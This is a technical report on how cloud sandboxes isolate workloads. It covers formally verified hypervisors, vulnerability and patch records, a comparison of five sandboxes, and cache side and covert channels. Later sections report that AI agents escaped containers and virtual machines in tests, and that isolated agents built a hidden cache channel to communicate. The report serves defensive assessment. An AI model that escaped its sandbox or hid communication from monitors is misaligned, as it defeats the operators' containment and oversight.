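Strict noninterference would also forbid ordinary work. If A encrypts a file and sends it through a network card that the host operates, the host sees different encrypted bytes in the two runs, even though it cannot read the file. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, therefore exempt data that a guest releases deliberately. Their model replaces each released value with one that depends only on the state of whoever reads it, so the two runs look the same again.

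Li and colleagues assume that a guest does not reveal its own data, on purpose or by accident, so their theorem does not prove that files cannot leave an environment. An agent could upload `setup.sh` through its own virtual network card, and the theorem would still hold.

### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to a few essential functions, with device drivers and file systems running as ordinary programs outside it. Its developers finished proving its functional correctness in 2009, and Amazon's engineers credit the project with first showing that anyone could verify a realistic operating system. The original paper, *seL4*, describes a machine-checked proof that connects an abstract specification to the kernel's code in the C programming language. Li and colleagues put the effort at ten person-years for 9,000 lines of code. The proof was about a quarter of a million lines long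 when the developers announced it, and it has grown since.

The developers later proved that the kernel can stop one program from altering another's data or learning from it without permission. For some versions, they also proved that the binary instructions the processor runs behave as the C code does, so those versions no longer depend on the compiler to translate the code correctly.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers still take on trust. On Arm processors this includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, which mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel. They also assume that about 1,200 lines of startup code work, that the hardware behaves as their model predicts, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Devices that can write to memory on their own must be absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof covers data that could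 pass between programs through the kernel's stored state, but not what a program could learn from timing.

These results were of limited use to a cloud provider. According to Li and colleagues, by 2021 the seL4 team had proved noninterference only for a version that used one processor core and could not run virtual machines. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes continuing work on a version for several cores and on mechanisms to prevent timing leaks.

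### SeKVM

Linux's developers did not write KVM with proof in mind. KVM and the rest of Linux have more than two million lines of code, and proving all of it at seL4's rate would take thousands of person-years. Li and colleagues at Columbia University instead split KVM in two. Their version, SeKVM, has a 3,800-line core that runs with more privilege than Linux and has sole control of guests' memory tables. Everything else, including Linux itself, is untrusted.

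Linux still allocates the machine's resources. When a guest needs another page of memory, Linux selects one. The core checks that the page does not belong to another guest or to the core itself, removes it from Linux's table, and only then adds it to the guest's. When the guest releases the page, the core fills it with zeros before Linux can assign it again. The core therefore protects guests from bugs in Linux's memory management code, which Firecracker relies on.

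Li and colleagues proved that noninterference holds however Linux and the other guests behave, even if an attacker controls them. Dividing the code took one person-year, and writing the proof with the proof assistant Coq took two. Most of the applications they tested lost less than 10% of their speed compared with running directly on the machine.

Li and colleagues also found five bugs in earlier versions of SeKVM while proving noninterference. In one, Linux proposed a 2 MiB page for a guest, and SeKVM's core checked the owner of only the first of the 512 small pages inside it, so Linux could reach the guest's memory. Another was a race condition in which one CPU could check a page's owner just before a second CPU gave the page to a guest, which left both Linux and the guest with access to it. Li and colleagues take these bugs as evidence that proving functional correctness is not enough,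 because the specification itself may be insecure.

A hypervisor bug can expose one guest's memory to another for only an instant. Suppose the hypervisor intends to give guest B the free machine page 899, while page 900 holds part of guest A's `setup.sh`. Faulty code first writes 900 in B's page table and corrects it to 899 with the next instruction. A lock keeps the hypervisor's other code from accessing the table until the correction is made. But the processor's translation hardware ignores software locks, so a program that B is running on another core could read page 900 before the correction. According to Li and colleagues, earlier proof methods would have accepted this code because they compared only the finished tables. Li and colleagues' method also counts the different tables another core could observe during the change. Correct code produces two, one before the change and one after,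 while the faulty code produces three.

The proof assumes that the machine model, the compiler and Coq are correct, and that guests encrypt their own disk and network data. It does not cover side channels. Li and colleagues also could not formally link their proofs about C code and assembly code, because nobody had built the verified compiler this would require.

SeKVM is a research system based on KVM for Arm processors in Linux 4.18. Firecracker uses ordinary KVM, so a provider that runs Firecracker could not cite this proof for its own microVMs unless it had adopted SeKVM.

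### The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026, on servers with its Graviton5 processors. The engine divides the work much as SeKVM does. The Nitro Hypervisor still creates virtual machines, schedules them and allocates their resources, but it must send the engine a request for any operation on a guest's memory or registers. The engine checks each request before carrying it out. According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the engine isolates guests mainly by controlling the second-stage translation tables.

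AWS designed the engine for verification from the beginning and wrote it in a restricted form of the programming language Rust, leaving out features that would complicate the proof. Saidi lists four properties that AWS has proved:

- *Confidentiality and integrity*: no unauthorized party can read or change a guest's private data. The engine must, for example, wipe memory before reusing it.
- *Functional correctness*: each verified hypercall, a request to the engine for a privileged operation, does what its specification requires. If a virtual processor asks to turn itself on, for instance, the engine must return the error "AlreadyOn" and change nothing else.
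- *Absence of runtime errors*: the code never reaches a condition that would make it stop, such as an attempt to use a value that does not exist.
- *Memory safety*: the code never reads or writes outside the memory it is meant to use.

AWS's engineers prove the last three together by showing that every call that starts in a permitted state finishes, and finishes in a state that the specification allows. They prove confidentiality and integrity separately. As in SeKVM, their definition of confidentiality makes an exception for data that a guest is permitted to release.

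The models and proofs totaled about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 by June 2026, all checked with Isabelle/HOL. AWS doesn't say in these accounts how many person-years the work took. Mulligan adds that the team used two other verification tools, Iris and Verus, to prove the engine's locks correct.

The proofs do not yet cover the whole engine. In the announcement, Mulligan claims correctness "for all operations", but later accounts are narrower. Saidi says the proofs cover only the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. In an abstract for a 2026 conference, Chong, Dockins and colleagues add guests' control of their own power state, various utility calls and some of the code that handles aborts, which occur, for example, when a guest tries to use memory it does not have. They have not yet verified how the engine manages devices connected through PCI, a standard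 way of connecting network cards and disks, or how it handles the virtual interrupt controller, which signals events to guests.

Like SeKVM's developers, AWS assumes that the compiler and the hardware are correct. Even if the proof is correct, a faulty compiler could turn verified source code into machine instructions that expose a page of memory. Its engineers also had to write their own formal description of the Graviton5 processor. If the real chip behaves differently, the theorem may not apply to it. They have tested whether the real system matches the formal specifications, but tests can miss cases where the two differ.

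The theorem also applies only where the engine is used. AWS's other processors do not have it, and Lambda's microVMs run without the Nitro Hypervisor, which contains the engine.

### Timing, devices, configuration and the control plane

A proof covers every input in its model and nothing outside the model, so it can support a part of an isolation claim only if the engineers modeled that part.

Timing is the clearest omission from these proofs. The definition of noninterference describes B's view of the machine in terms of values such as bytes and registers. If that view omits how long a memory access takes, two runs can count as identical even though B could tell them apart with a clock. The developers of seL4 and SeKVM state explicitly that their proofs don't cover timing leaks. None of the four properties AWS lists mentions timing either, and AWS relies on other measures, such as giving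 most guests their own processor cores. The component claim about shared-hardware timing therefore needs separate evidence.

The proofs only partly cover devices. Li and colleagues proved that SeKVM's core controls the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. On Nitro servers, the engine is responsible for access to devices, but its code for managing PCI devices is still unverified. If that code also sets up the IOMMU's tables, which seems likely, a mistake there could let a device assigned to guest B read guest A's memory. That would be a gap in the claim that guests' memory is isolated, which the proof otherwise supports best. The software on the Nitro Cards is further outside the proof's scope because the cards are separate computers.

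A correct proof may not apply to a system because of how the system is configured. The seL4 project warns that its integrity result holds only if nobody has given two supposedly isolated programs permission to write to each other's memory. For some versions of seL4, the developers have verified a program that sets up these permissions from a written description. AWS keeps its engine always on so that customers cannot forget to enable it, but the network rules they choose are not part of the engine.

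A verified core protects against some of the control plane's mistakes. If faulty instructions lead the Nitro Hypervisor to propose giving a guest a page that another guest is using, the engine should refuse. But the engine does not check whether a disk belongs to the right customer, so it would not stop the control plane from attaching customer A's disk to customer B's guest.

AWS has verified some code closer to the control plane. The summary of a conference talk (Wilson, 2026) mentions earlier proofs about startup firmware and about the code that receives requests on the Nitro Controller, the main Nitro Card. Such proofs can show that the card handles a command correctly, but not that the control plane sent the right command.

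### What a small verified core changes

The seL4 developers argue that these assumptions are not a weakness of proof. Every system depends on its hardware and startup code, but few have a complete list of what they depend on. With such a list, a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific questions instead of searching thousands of lines of code for any possible mistake.

seL4's record supports this argument. Its developers report no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In that time, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the startup code, and in code that depended on assumptions about the compiler and hardware. They also found defects in unverified versions that use several cores or Intel's virtualization features. This is their own account, but they had little reason to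 exaggerate the defects in the unverified parts. Much the same people worked on the verified and unverified code, which suggests that proof made a difference beyond careful programming.

Compilers provide some independent evidence. In a study that seL4's developers quote, researchers tested several C compilers for errors with automatically generated programs. CompCert, which has a correctness proof, was the only one in which they had found no wrong output code by early 2011, after about six years of processor time.

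A verified core in a hypervisor reduces the amount of software that can expose a guest's memory. SeKVM's users have to trust a few thousand lines and their assumptions instead of two million lines of Linux and KVM. On Graviton5, an attacker who took over the rest of the Nitro Hypervisor would still have to get past the engine to read `setup.sh` in memory. This strongly supports the component claim about memory, within the verified calls, and substantially supports the claim about host software.

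The argument is weaker for the other component claims because their routes do not all pass through the core. A smaller hypervisor does not make a network filter stricter or a shared package service safer. Someone also has to check that the proof's model of the machine matches the real one. For SeKVM, that model alone is about 1,800 lines, nearly half the length of the core it helps to verify.

Outsiders can do only part of this checking for the Nitro engine. Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026) lists a technical white paper on the engine as open for public review, and both Saidi and Amazon Science refer readers to it for the assumptions. AWS has also released AutoCorrode, the general-purpose proof software it built for the project. Participants in the PLDI conference tutorial *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) could work on examples from the engine's proofs.

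InfoQ (2026) reported in January that AWS would give customers access to the engine's complete source code and proofs. When the engine became generally available in June, Saidi still described access for third parties as a plan. As of early October 2026, AWS does not appear to have provided that access. The outside review of Nitro that Saidi cites, by the security firm NCC Group, dates from 2023, before AWS announced the engine.

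If AWS releases the proofs, rerunning them should be easy. Isabelle checked a version of about 250,000 lines in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Reviewers would need much longer to read the model of the processor, the definition of what a guest can observe and the list of permitted releases, and rerunning the proofs would not reveal a mistake in any of these.

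## What vulnerability records and escape tests show

Most hypervisors have not been formally verified, and even with SeKVM and the Nitro engine, much of the surrounding software remains unverified. The main evidence about this unverified software comes from people who try to break it. Researchers publish the flaws they find, compete for prizes and, more recently, have AI agents try to escape from sandboxes. Their results apply mainly to the component claim about host software.

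Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each published flaw a number, and many entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10. An entry identifies a flaw in certain versions of one program but does not usually show which providers run those versions.

### How a flaw becomes an escape

Emulated devices are a common source of vulnerabilities because the VMM handles values that the guest chose. If a device's code writes outside its allotted memory, the guest may be able to corrupt the VMM's other data and eventually control the VMM. Firecracker had a flaw of this kind until April 2026 (CVE-2026-5747), although Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published exploit that reached the host. The jailer, Firecracker's second barrier, also had a flaw that year that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host.

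The best-known older case is VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller. Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed it in 2015. The faulty code dated from 2004, and guests could often reach it even without a floppy drive.

Mistakes in memory handling take two main forms. A hypervisor may give a guest a page that belongs to someone else, as early versions of SeKVM could. Or a host program may keep using memory after releasing it, when that memory may already hold something else. Cloud Hypervisor, the VMM in the Arrakis sandbox, had the second fault in its virtual disk until May 2026 (CVE-2026-45782). According to the official advisory, an attacker could use it to escape fully from the guest to the host.

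Containers are also exposed to flaws in the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite two flaws in vsock, Linux's system for communication between guests and hosts, as an example. An attacker in a container could use them against the host's kernel, while an attacker in a microVM would gain control only of the guest's kernel. gVisor largely avoids these flaws because the Sentry does not pass vsock calls on to the host.

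The programs that set up containers are another weak point because they run with high privileges on the host during setup. Three flaws published in November 2025 affected runc, the program that starts Daytona's containers, when it sets up which files a container can see. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Wiz found ways to escape containers through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. AI services often need this access, so a provider may have to trust the toolkit as well as the kernel.

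A misconfiguration can open the same routes even when the code has no flaws. Daytona, for instance, starts its containers in privileged mode, which switches off several of Linux's protections. Choices like this rarely get a CVE number, so a count of published flaws leaves most of them out.

Some flaws expose files without giving the attacker control of anything. Cloud Hypervisor supports a disk format in which one disk image can refer to another file for part of its contents. Until February 2026, a guest could abuse this feature to read data from the host (CVE-2026-27211). The example claim about `setup.sh` would fail if such a flaw could expose the file, even if the VMM kept running normally.

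### Attacks, contests and bounties

Criminals and spies also use hypervisor escapes. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, patched three flaws in VMware's hypervisor products and said it had information suggesting that attackers had already used them. An attacker with administrator rights inside a guest could combine the flaws to reach the host. The need for administrator rights would not protect a public cloud, because every malicious tenant has them in its own guest.

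Contests provide more controlled evidence. At Pwn2Own, researchers attack current versions of products in front of judges, and vendors then receive the details so they can fix the flaws. At the Berlin event in May 2025, a researcher from STAR Labs won $150,000 for an exploit against VMware's ESXi hypervisor. Google's kvmCTF, which opened in 2024, offers up to $250,000 for a full escape from a KVM guest and smaller amounts for partial results, such as reading the host's memory.

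These prices are easy to over-interpret. They are what a sponsor will pay, which can be far more or less than it costs to find an escape. A successful entry proves that a particular version had a usable flaw and that skilled people could find it in the time they had. An unclaimed reward may mean that the software is very strong, but it may also mean that few people tried or that someone found a better-paying buyer for a flaw.

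### A comparison of five sandboxes

Vulnerability records for different products are hard to compare because the products differ in age, size and popularity. Andronchik and Lokhmakov applied the same measures to five sandbox products. They counted system calls and tested whether a program inside each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that past exploits had used. They also ran 28 checks for details of the host that the sandbox should have hidden. Finally, they counted the flaws published between 20 May 2024 and 20 May 2026 in each product's engine, the software that does the isolating.

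Two further measures concern maintenance. One is how long a product keeps using an old version of its engine. The other is fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes.

| Product (engine) | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Checks that revealed host details, of 28 | Published flaws in two years (escapes) | Public fuzzing | Engine version in May 2026 |
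|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | 18 tests written, but not run regularly | Unchanged for 471 days |
| E2B, self-hosted (Firecracker) | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | None | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 11 | 0 | 0 | None | Updated every 1–3 months |
| gVisor (gVisor) | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Continuous | Current |
| Daytona (runc) | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | 2 narrow tests | Current |

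The "escapes" include flaws that might allow an escape but for which nobody has published a working exploit.

Microsandbox and Daytona both score 11 in the first column, but a program in microsandbox calls the guest's own kernel, while a program in Daytona calls the host's. Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out that being able to reach a feature does not mean being able to exploit it. Arrakis scores worst partly because it gives guests access to KVM's interface.

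Leaking host details is less serious than leaking files, but it can help an attacker. Daytona revealed the host's kernel version and the revision of its processor's internal software, which together suggest what known attacks might still work. It also revealed the serial numbers of the physical disks, which a program could use to recognize the same machine later. gVisor revealed how much memory the host had and the manufacturer's name for the machine. Arrakis revealed the processor model, but its operator can change that setting.

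The size of the attack surface only partly explains the history of flaws. Firecracker had the tightest system call filter of those the study could measure, yet both of its flaws were potential routes to the host. A filter limits what an attacker can do after taking over the VMM, but it cannot remove a mistake in the VMM's own device code. The pattern is clearer at the extremes. gVisor had the smallest surface and no published escapes, while runc, which relies on the host's kernel for everything, had the most escapes.

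Cloud Hypervisor had a fuzzing test for its virtual disk, but its automatic checks only confirmed that the test could be built and didn't run it. A member of the Qubes OS security team found the disk flaw by reading the code. Running the test might have found the flaw earlier.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also asked whether an operator could add seven standard Linux protections around each engine. One did not apply to their test machine. According to the study, operators of the three microVM products could add any of the other six without changing the product's source code, though it did not test most of them. Five were unavailable in Daytona, so its operators could do little to strengthen the sandbox, although they received security fixes promptly. Arrakis's operators could strengthen their sandbox, but its engine was more than a year old.

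The study judges each product on resistance to escape, hiding of host details, room for extra protection and speed of patching, but gives no overall ranking. No product meets all four standards without reservations, and only gVisor does so on resistance to escape. That judgment rests partly on the lack of published gVisor escapes in the period, which would be weak evidence alone, but gVisor's continuous fuzzing and small attack surface support it.

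The results date from May 2026, and at least some of the products have probably changed since. The study included no attempts to exploit any flaw. It was limited to public work on each engine, so Firecracker's "none" under fuzzing may understate the testing by AWS, which quite possibly runs such tests internally.

### Why counts mislead

libkrun has no published flaws at all, which could mean that it is the safest of the five engines. It is fairly small, at about 72,000 lines of code, compared with 310,000 for runc. But it is also obscure. On GitHub, where programmers share code, about 2,100 users had marked libkrun as a favourite, against 34,200 for Firecracker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing of libkrun and no academic study of its security. They leave it out of their ranking of flaw histories, on the grounds that a project with few people looking will have few findings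 whatever the quality of its code.

The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years, while the five engines together had 11. The kernel is vastly larger and researchers study it intensively, so the ratio is weak evidence of the code's relative quality. The comparison does show that the engine counts omit most of the flaws that could matter to a container, because those are listed under Linux.

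Projects also differ in what they publish and when. gVisor's developers tend to release a fix for a flaw and publish a CVE entry months later. In the four most recent cases, the gap was 165 to 458 days. A count of gVisor's published flaws made in early 2024 would have missed several that its developers had already fixed. Other fixes never get an entry because the programmer who made the change took the flaw for an ordinary bug.

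Even a careful database search can miscount flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov first searched OSV.dev, a large database of flaws in open-source software, and found nothing for four of the five engines, although three of those four had published flaws elsewhere. Databases also add entries late. In one database, the number of Linux flaws recorded for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 in six weeks as missing entries were added.

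Severity scores have similar problems. One source gave Cloud Hypervisor's disk-image flaw 7.2 out of 10 and another gave it 9.1, because they disagreed about whether an attacker could exploit it over a network. A provider that promises to patch "critical" flaws within a week would have had to meet that deadline under the second score but not the first.

A count of published vulnerabilities is more useful with information about who searched for them and how hard. If only a few flaws have been published despite several years of continuous fuzzing and a large reward for finding them, that suggests the easy mistakes are gone. But no hypervisor's vulnerability record would have revealed the route that OpenAI's agents took to Hugging Face.

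### From discovery to patch

For a customer, the number of flaws an engine has had matters less than how long each one left the machine running their software exposed. Exposure begins when anyone who might misuse the flaw discovers it and ends when the fix is running on that machine.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a VMM on 1 March and reports it privately. The developers release a fix on 20 March and publish the CVE entry the same day. A company whose sandbox product uses the VMM adopts the new version on 10 May, and an operator installs the product's update and restarts its guests on 15 May. The public record shows zero days between disclosure and fix, but the operator's machines had a known flaw for 75 days: 19 before the fix existed, 51 while the product used the old version, and 5 until the restart. If an attacker had found the same flaw on 1 February, the exposure would be 103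 days, and only the attacker would know when it began.

The zero in that example is typical. For almost every flaw in runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, the developers published the fix and the announcement together. Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that this measures how well the developers coordinate their announcements, and that the delays that matter to operators come later. By about 21 May 2026, they had found the following:

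| Flaw | Fixed version released | What the product was using | Delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor, disk-image leak | 20 February 2026 | Arrakis: a version it adopted in February 2025 | At least 90 days |
| Cloud Hypervisor, virtual disk | 14 May 2026 | Arrakis: the same version | At least 7 days |
| Firecracker, device code | 7 April 2026 | E2B, self-hosted: a copy it adopted in April 2025 | At least 44 days |

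Cloud Hypervisor's developers had issued 12 releases since Arrakis last updated, so they were not to blame. E2B had prepared two newer copies of Firecracker in May, at least one of which fixed an unrelated problem, but its default installation used neither. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not tell whether E2B's modified copy contained the fix for the flaw in Firecracker's jailer.

Whether a machine is exposed can also depend on where its software came from. Daytona's normal installation gets runc from Docker, which had included the November 2025 fixes. An operator who used Ubuntu 24.04's runc package would have remained exposed to all three flaws, because Ubuntu's maintainers judged the changes too intrusive to add to that release.

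gVisor's practice of fixing first and announcing later is good for anyone who always runs the latest version, since the fix arrives before the flaw becomes public. An operator who updates only in response to security announcements is worse off. gVisor released a fix for one flaw on 23 March 2024 and announced it about a year later. Until then, such an operator would have had no particular reason to install it, although anyone reading gVisor's public source code could have seen the change.

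According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the developers of Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, fixed a serious flaw in its source code in February 2026 without knowing it was a security problem. They did not release a new version at the time, so people who had installed every available update were still exposed until OpenAI found the flaw while testing its own defences and reported it.

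A provider that wants credit for fast patching should therefore report when fixes reached running machines, including machines whose guests stay up for weeks. Updating the VMM's program file does not by itself change a VMM process that is already running. The provider should also count fixes that arrived without a security label.

### AI agents as attackers

Three sets of tests in 2026 measured how well AI agents can escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested models in containers with known weaknesses planted in them. Leading models reliably got out through common misconfigurations but not through the hardest flaws, until the later Claude Mythos Preview came close to solving the whole benchmark. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), written for the security company Trail of Bits, reports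 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped three times from an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine on Dinaburg's computer, counting one attempt that crashed the host before it finished. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described agents escaping from hardened virtual machines during tests of the company's own defences.

The most immediate consequence is that delays in patching publicly known flaws look much more dangerous. Operators often delay a patch if nobody has published an exploit, because writing one for a hypervisor has taken rare skills and a lot of time. About an hour after Dinaburg started the agent, it was testing its own exploit for a flaw that researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier and for which he knew of no public exploit. An attacker with such an agent could take advantage of a 44- or 90-day delay without waiting for someone else to publish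 an exploit.

An attacker who can read every component's source code and history can also identify important fixes for flaws that have no CVE number. Before the second escape, Dinaburg had installed the updates that his version of Linux offered, but the agent used flaws in a component he had not heard of. The fixes for those flaws had not reached him, and one of the flaws had no CVE number.

Patching everything would not have been enough either. In the third escape, the agent combined one flaw that Linux's developers had already fixed with three that were unknown at the time. Anyone giving an assurance against this kind of attacker cannot assume that a fully patched system has no usable flaws, and has to explain what would stop the attacker after the first barrier failed.

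Persistence is another difference. Marchand and colleagues found that each doubling of the computing budget improved success by roughly the same amount. Many of their attempts cost about a dollar. Dinaburg's agent worked for around 12 hours at a stretch, dropping approaches that failed and trying others. A statement that a sandbox "withstood testing by AI agents" should therefore include the model and the budget. In the container study, the first models had 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt and the later ones had 100 million. OpenAI's whole campaign used hundreds of billions.

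Escaping a badly configured container is now cheap, but nobody has published a comparable cost figure for escaping a well-configured microVM. The scale of OpenAI's campaign leaves open the possibility that this cost is still high.

### How far the results apply to a hardened cloud

Dinaburg's machine was easier to attack than a good cloud server. It ran an older version of Linux, and he had switched off its protections against processor flaws. It also used QEMU, which imitates far more devices than Firecracker does, although before the last escape he rebuilt QEMU with only the features he needed. Because he expected the guest to crash, he started the agent on the host itself, with a connection into the guest. The agent could therefore learn about the host in a way that a cloud customer normally could not, though he thought he could check any final exploit for cheating.

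The agent repeatedly locked up the host, and Dinaburg's main task was to restart it. A cloud provider has an advantage here, because a series of crashes linked to one guest on a server with many customers should prompt an investigation. But the provider can rely on this only if someone reads the crash reports quickly, and an attacker with many accounts could spread the crashes across many machines.

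The agent's first attempt used a flaw in the host's Linux kernel, and many clouds also use Linux and KVM. The result is therefore relevant beyond one person's computer, but it doesn't show that the same agent could escape from AWS.

We can learn even less about large clouds from the container tests. Marchand and colleagues planted a known weakness in every task, told the models to escape and excluded attacks on hypervisors. They observe that large providers generally use microVMs or gVisor, while plain containers are common in open-source agent tools and on developers' own machines. While the researchers were building the tests, however, models found four unintended ways out, two of them through default login details. This finding applies widely, because a busy operator can leave such gaps if specialists can leave them in a system designed to study escapes.

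OpenAI's result is the hardest to dismiss because its targets were closer to what a careful provider would use. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) lists restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity checks, traffic filters and systems that stop a run when they detect dangerous activity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) adds that the company was reporting flaws to several microVM projects. Other operators may therefore have been running some of the same faulty software.

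The conditions favoured the attackers because OpenAI gave its agents source code, configuration details and descriptions of possible weaknesses, and let them work on isolated copies of its systems. An outside attacker would know less about a private cloud, but much of the relevant software is open source, and an insider or a thief could supply the rest. A cautious assurance should therefore not depend on the design staying secret.

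OpenAI's account, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, also contains some evidence for layered defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet by using unknown software flaws and OpenAI's configuration mistakes. Yet the company says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is OpenAI's judgment of its own system, and it doesn't rule out a route that is harder to use. Still, it suggests that carrying a file away unnoticed is considerably harder than breaking out of one virtual machine.

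A provider could reasonably stop claiming that no guest can escape, which is a poor claim for unproved software if the attacker may be a capable agent with a large budget. It could better support the narrower claim that an attacker who takes over the VMM is still inside a second barrier with different code, that an escape should raise an alarm, and that fixes reach every running server within a stated number of days. An outsider could check each part, and none depends on the next flaw staying undiscovered.

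## What experiments show about leaks through shared hardware

The escapes in those tests relied on mistakes in software or configuration. Information can also leak between guests when the hypervisor, VMM and page tables all work as designed, because the guests share hardware and can slow each other down. The component claim about shared-hardware timing covers these leaks. Proofs about hypervisors mostly leave out timing, so the main evidence comes from researchers who build a leak on a real machine and measure how fast it carries data.

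### How two guests affect each other's timing

Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. Each core has its own caches, and the cores on a chip usually share a larger one. A cache is divided into groups of slots called sets, and the address of a piece of data determines which set it can occupy. When a set is full, new data replaces old data.

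Guest B can use a technique called Prime+Probe to learn what guest A is doing. B reads enough of its own data to fill one cache set, waits while A runs, and then reads the same data again, timing each read. If every read takes about 40 processor cycles, A has not used the set. If one read takes 200, that data had to come from main memory, so A probably used the set. This tells B something about the addresses A used, even though B has not read any of A's memory. If A's encryption program looks up a value in a table at a position that depends on its key, those addresses reveal part of the key.

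Other shared parts leak in similar ways. A branch predictor records which way programs went at earlier decision points to predict what they will do next, so one guest's history can change another's speed. A memory chip returns data faster if the row holding it is already open. A disk responds more slowly when it is busy with a neighbour's requests. When guests take turns on a core, each can detect from gaps in its own running time that something else was using the core.

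In a side channel, B can use only the signal its victim happens to produce. In a covert channel, the sender is willing, so it can use the cache heavily to send "1", leave it alone to send "0", and repeat anything B missed. Covert channels are therefore usually much faster, and their speed is a poor guide to how quickly an attacker could steal data from an unwilling neighbour.

### Finding a neighbour on Amazon EC2

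An attacker who wants a particular victim's data must first get onto the victim's machine. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, tested how hard this was on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. They found that a machine's internal network address revealed roughly where it was and what type of virtual machine it hosted. EC2 also tended to place virtual machines that started at about the same time on the same few servers.

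The researchers launched a virtual machine of their own to act as the victim, waited up to five minutes, and then launched 20 more from another account. In 12 of 30 attempts, at least one of the 20 landed on the victim's server. The cost was a few dollars. In a separate test, the attackers did just as well when they started up to two days after the victims.

Ristenpart and colleagues checked whether two virtual machines shared a server by comparing the network address of dom0, which handled each server's traffic. They confirmed this method with a covert channel through the disk. The sender read from random places on the disk to send a 1 and did nothing to send a 0, while the receiver timed its own reads. Of 62 five-bit messages sent between virtual machines that the address check had placed on the same server, 60 arrived correctly and the other two had one wrong bit each.

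An attacker could learn less from an unwilling neighbour. On EC2, the researchers could estimate how many requests a neighbour's website was receiving. On a similar machine in their laboratory, they detected when a neighbour's user pressed a key, missing about 5% of keystrokes and timing the rest to within about 13 milliseconds. Earlier research had shown that such timings help to guess a password. The keystroke detection worked only while both guests were using the same core, which the researchers estimated would be about a quarter of the time on EC2. They did not steal an encryption key, and they explained that this was harder because guests moved between cores and other customers were active on the machine.

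AWS has since replaced dom0 and now gives most guests their own cores, so these methods no longer apply as described. But the study showed that customers cannot rely on attackers being unable to find their server. It also gave cloud customers a reason to care about covert channels, which could let code in a sandbox communicate even when the sandbox blocks the network. Ordinary customers who want to communicate can simply use the network.

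### A fast covert channel

The fastest of the 2009 covert channels, which used the cache, carried about 0.2 bits a second. In *Hello from the Other Side* (2017), Maurice, Weber and colleagues achieved several hundred thousand bits a second between ordinary programs in separate virtual machines, over a million times faster. Their channel was reliable enough to carry SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer.

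Other programs on the machine also use the cache and can corrupt the message, so the researchers added error detection and correction. The sender transmits extra bits calculated from the message, and the receiver uses them to find and repair mistakes. In their white paper *Hello From The Other Side*, team members Schwarz and Weber report that the channel made no errors in Amazon's cloud. They also point out that most proposed defences worked by adding noise to the cache, which error correction can overcome. In their 2017 slides, they blamed the design of the hardware, not a software bug, and said they knew of no countermeasure.

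Both virtual machines belonged to the researchers and had to cooperate on the same server, so the experiment did not steal anyone else's data. It is more relevant to an agent sandbox, where the program that holds `setup.sh` may be trying to leak it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that when it asked agents in separate microVMs to communicate, they built a channel of this kind through the processor's cache.

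### VMScape

The attacks so far infer data from a neighbour's activity, but transient execution attacks read the contents of memory. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts work before it can check the prediction. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, where an attacker can detect it by timing. In Spectre, the best-known of these attacks, published in 2018, the attacker trains the processor to predict wrongly so that the victim's own code briefly fetches a secret.

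VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, attacks the host from a guest. On the affected processors, the branch predictor did not fully separate a guest's history from that of QEMU, the VMM. A malicious guest could therefore influence what the processor guessed while running QEMU. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack needed no changes to QEMU or its default settings. It read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor, and took 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes) to find and copy a disk encryption key. Daily Security Review's *VMScape Attack Bypasses Hypervisor Isolation on AMD and Intel CPUs* gives an accuracy of 98.7% for individual bytes, but an overall success rate of 43%.

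The researchers told the manufacturers about VMSCAPE in June 2025. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists all of AMD's Zen processors and several generations of Intel's as affected. Linux now clears the branch predictor's history after a guest runs and before the VMM runs. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) states that the company's existing protections can deal with the problem and that its engineers helped apply them in Linux.

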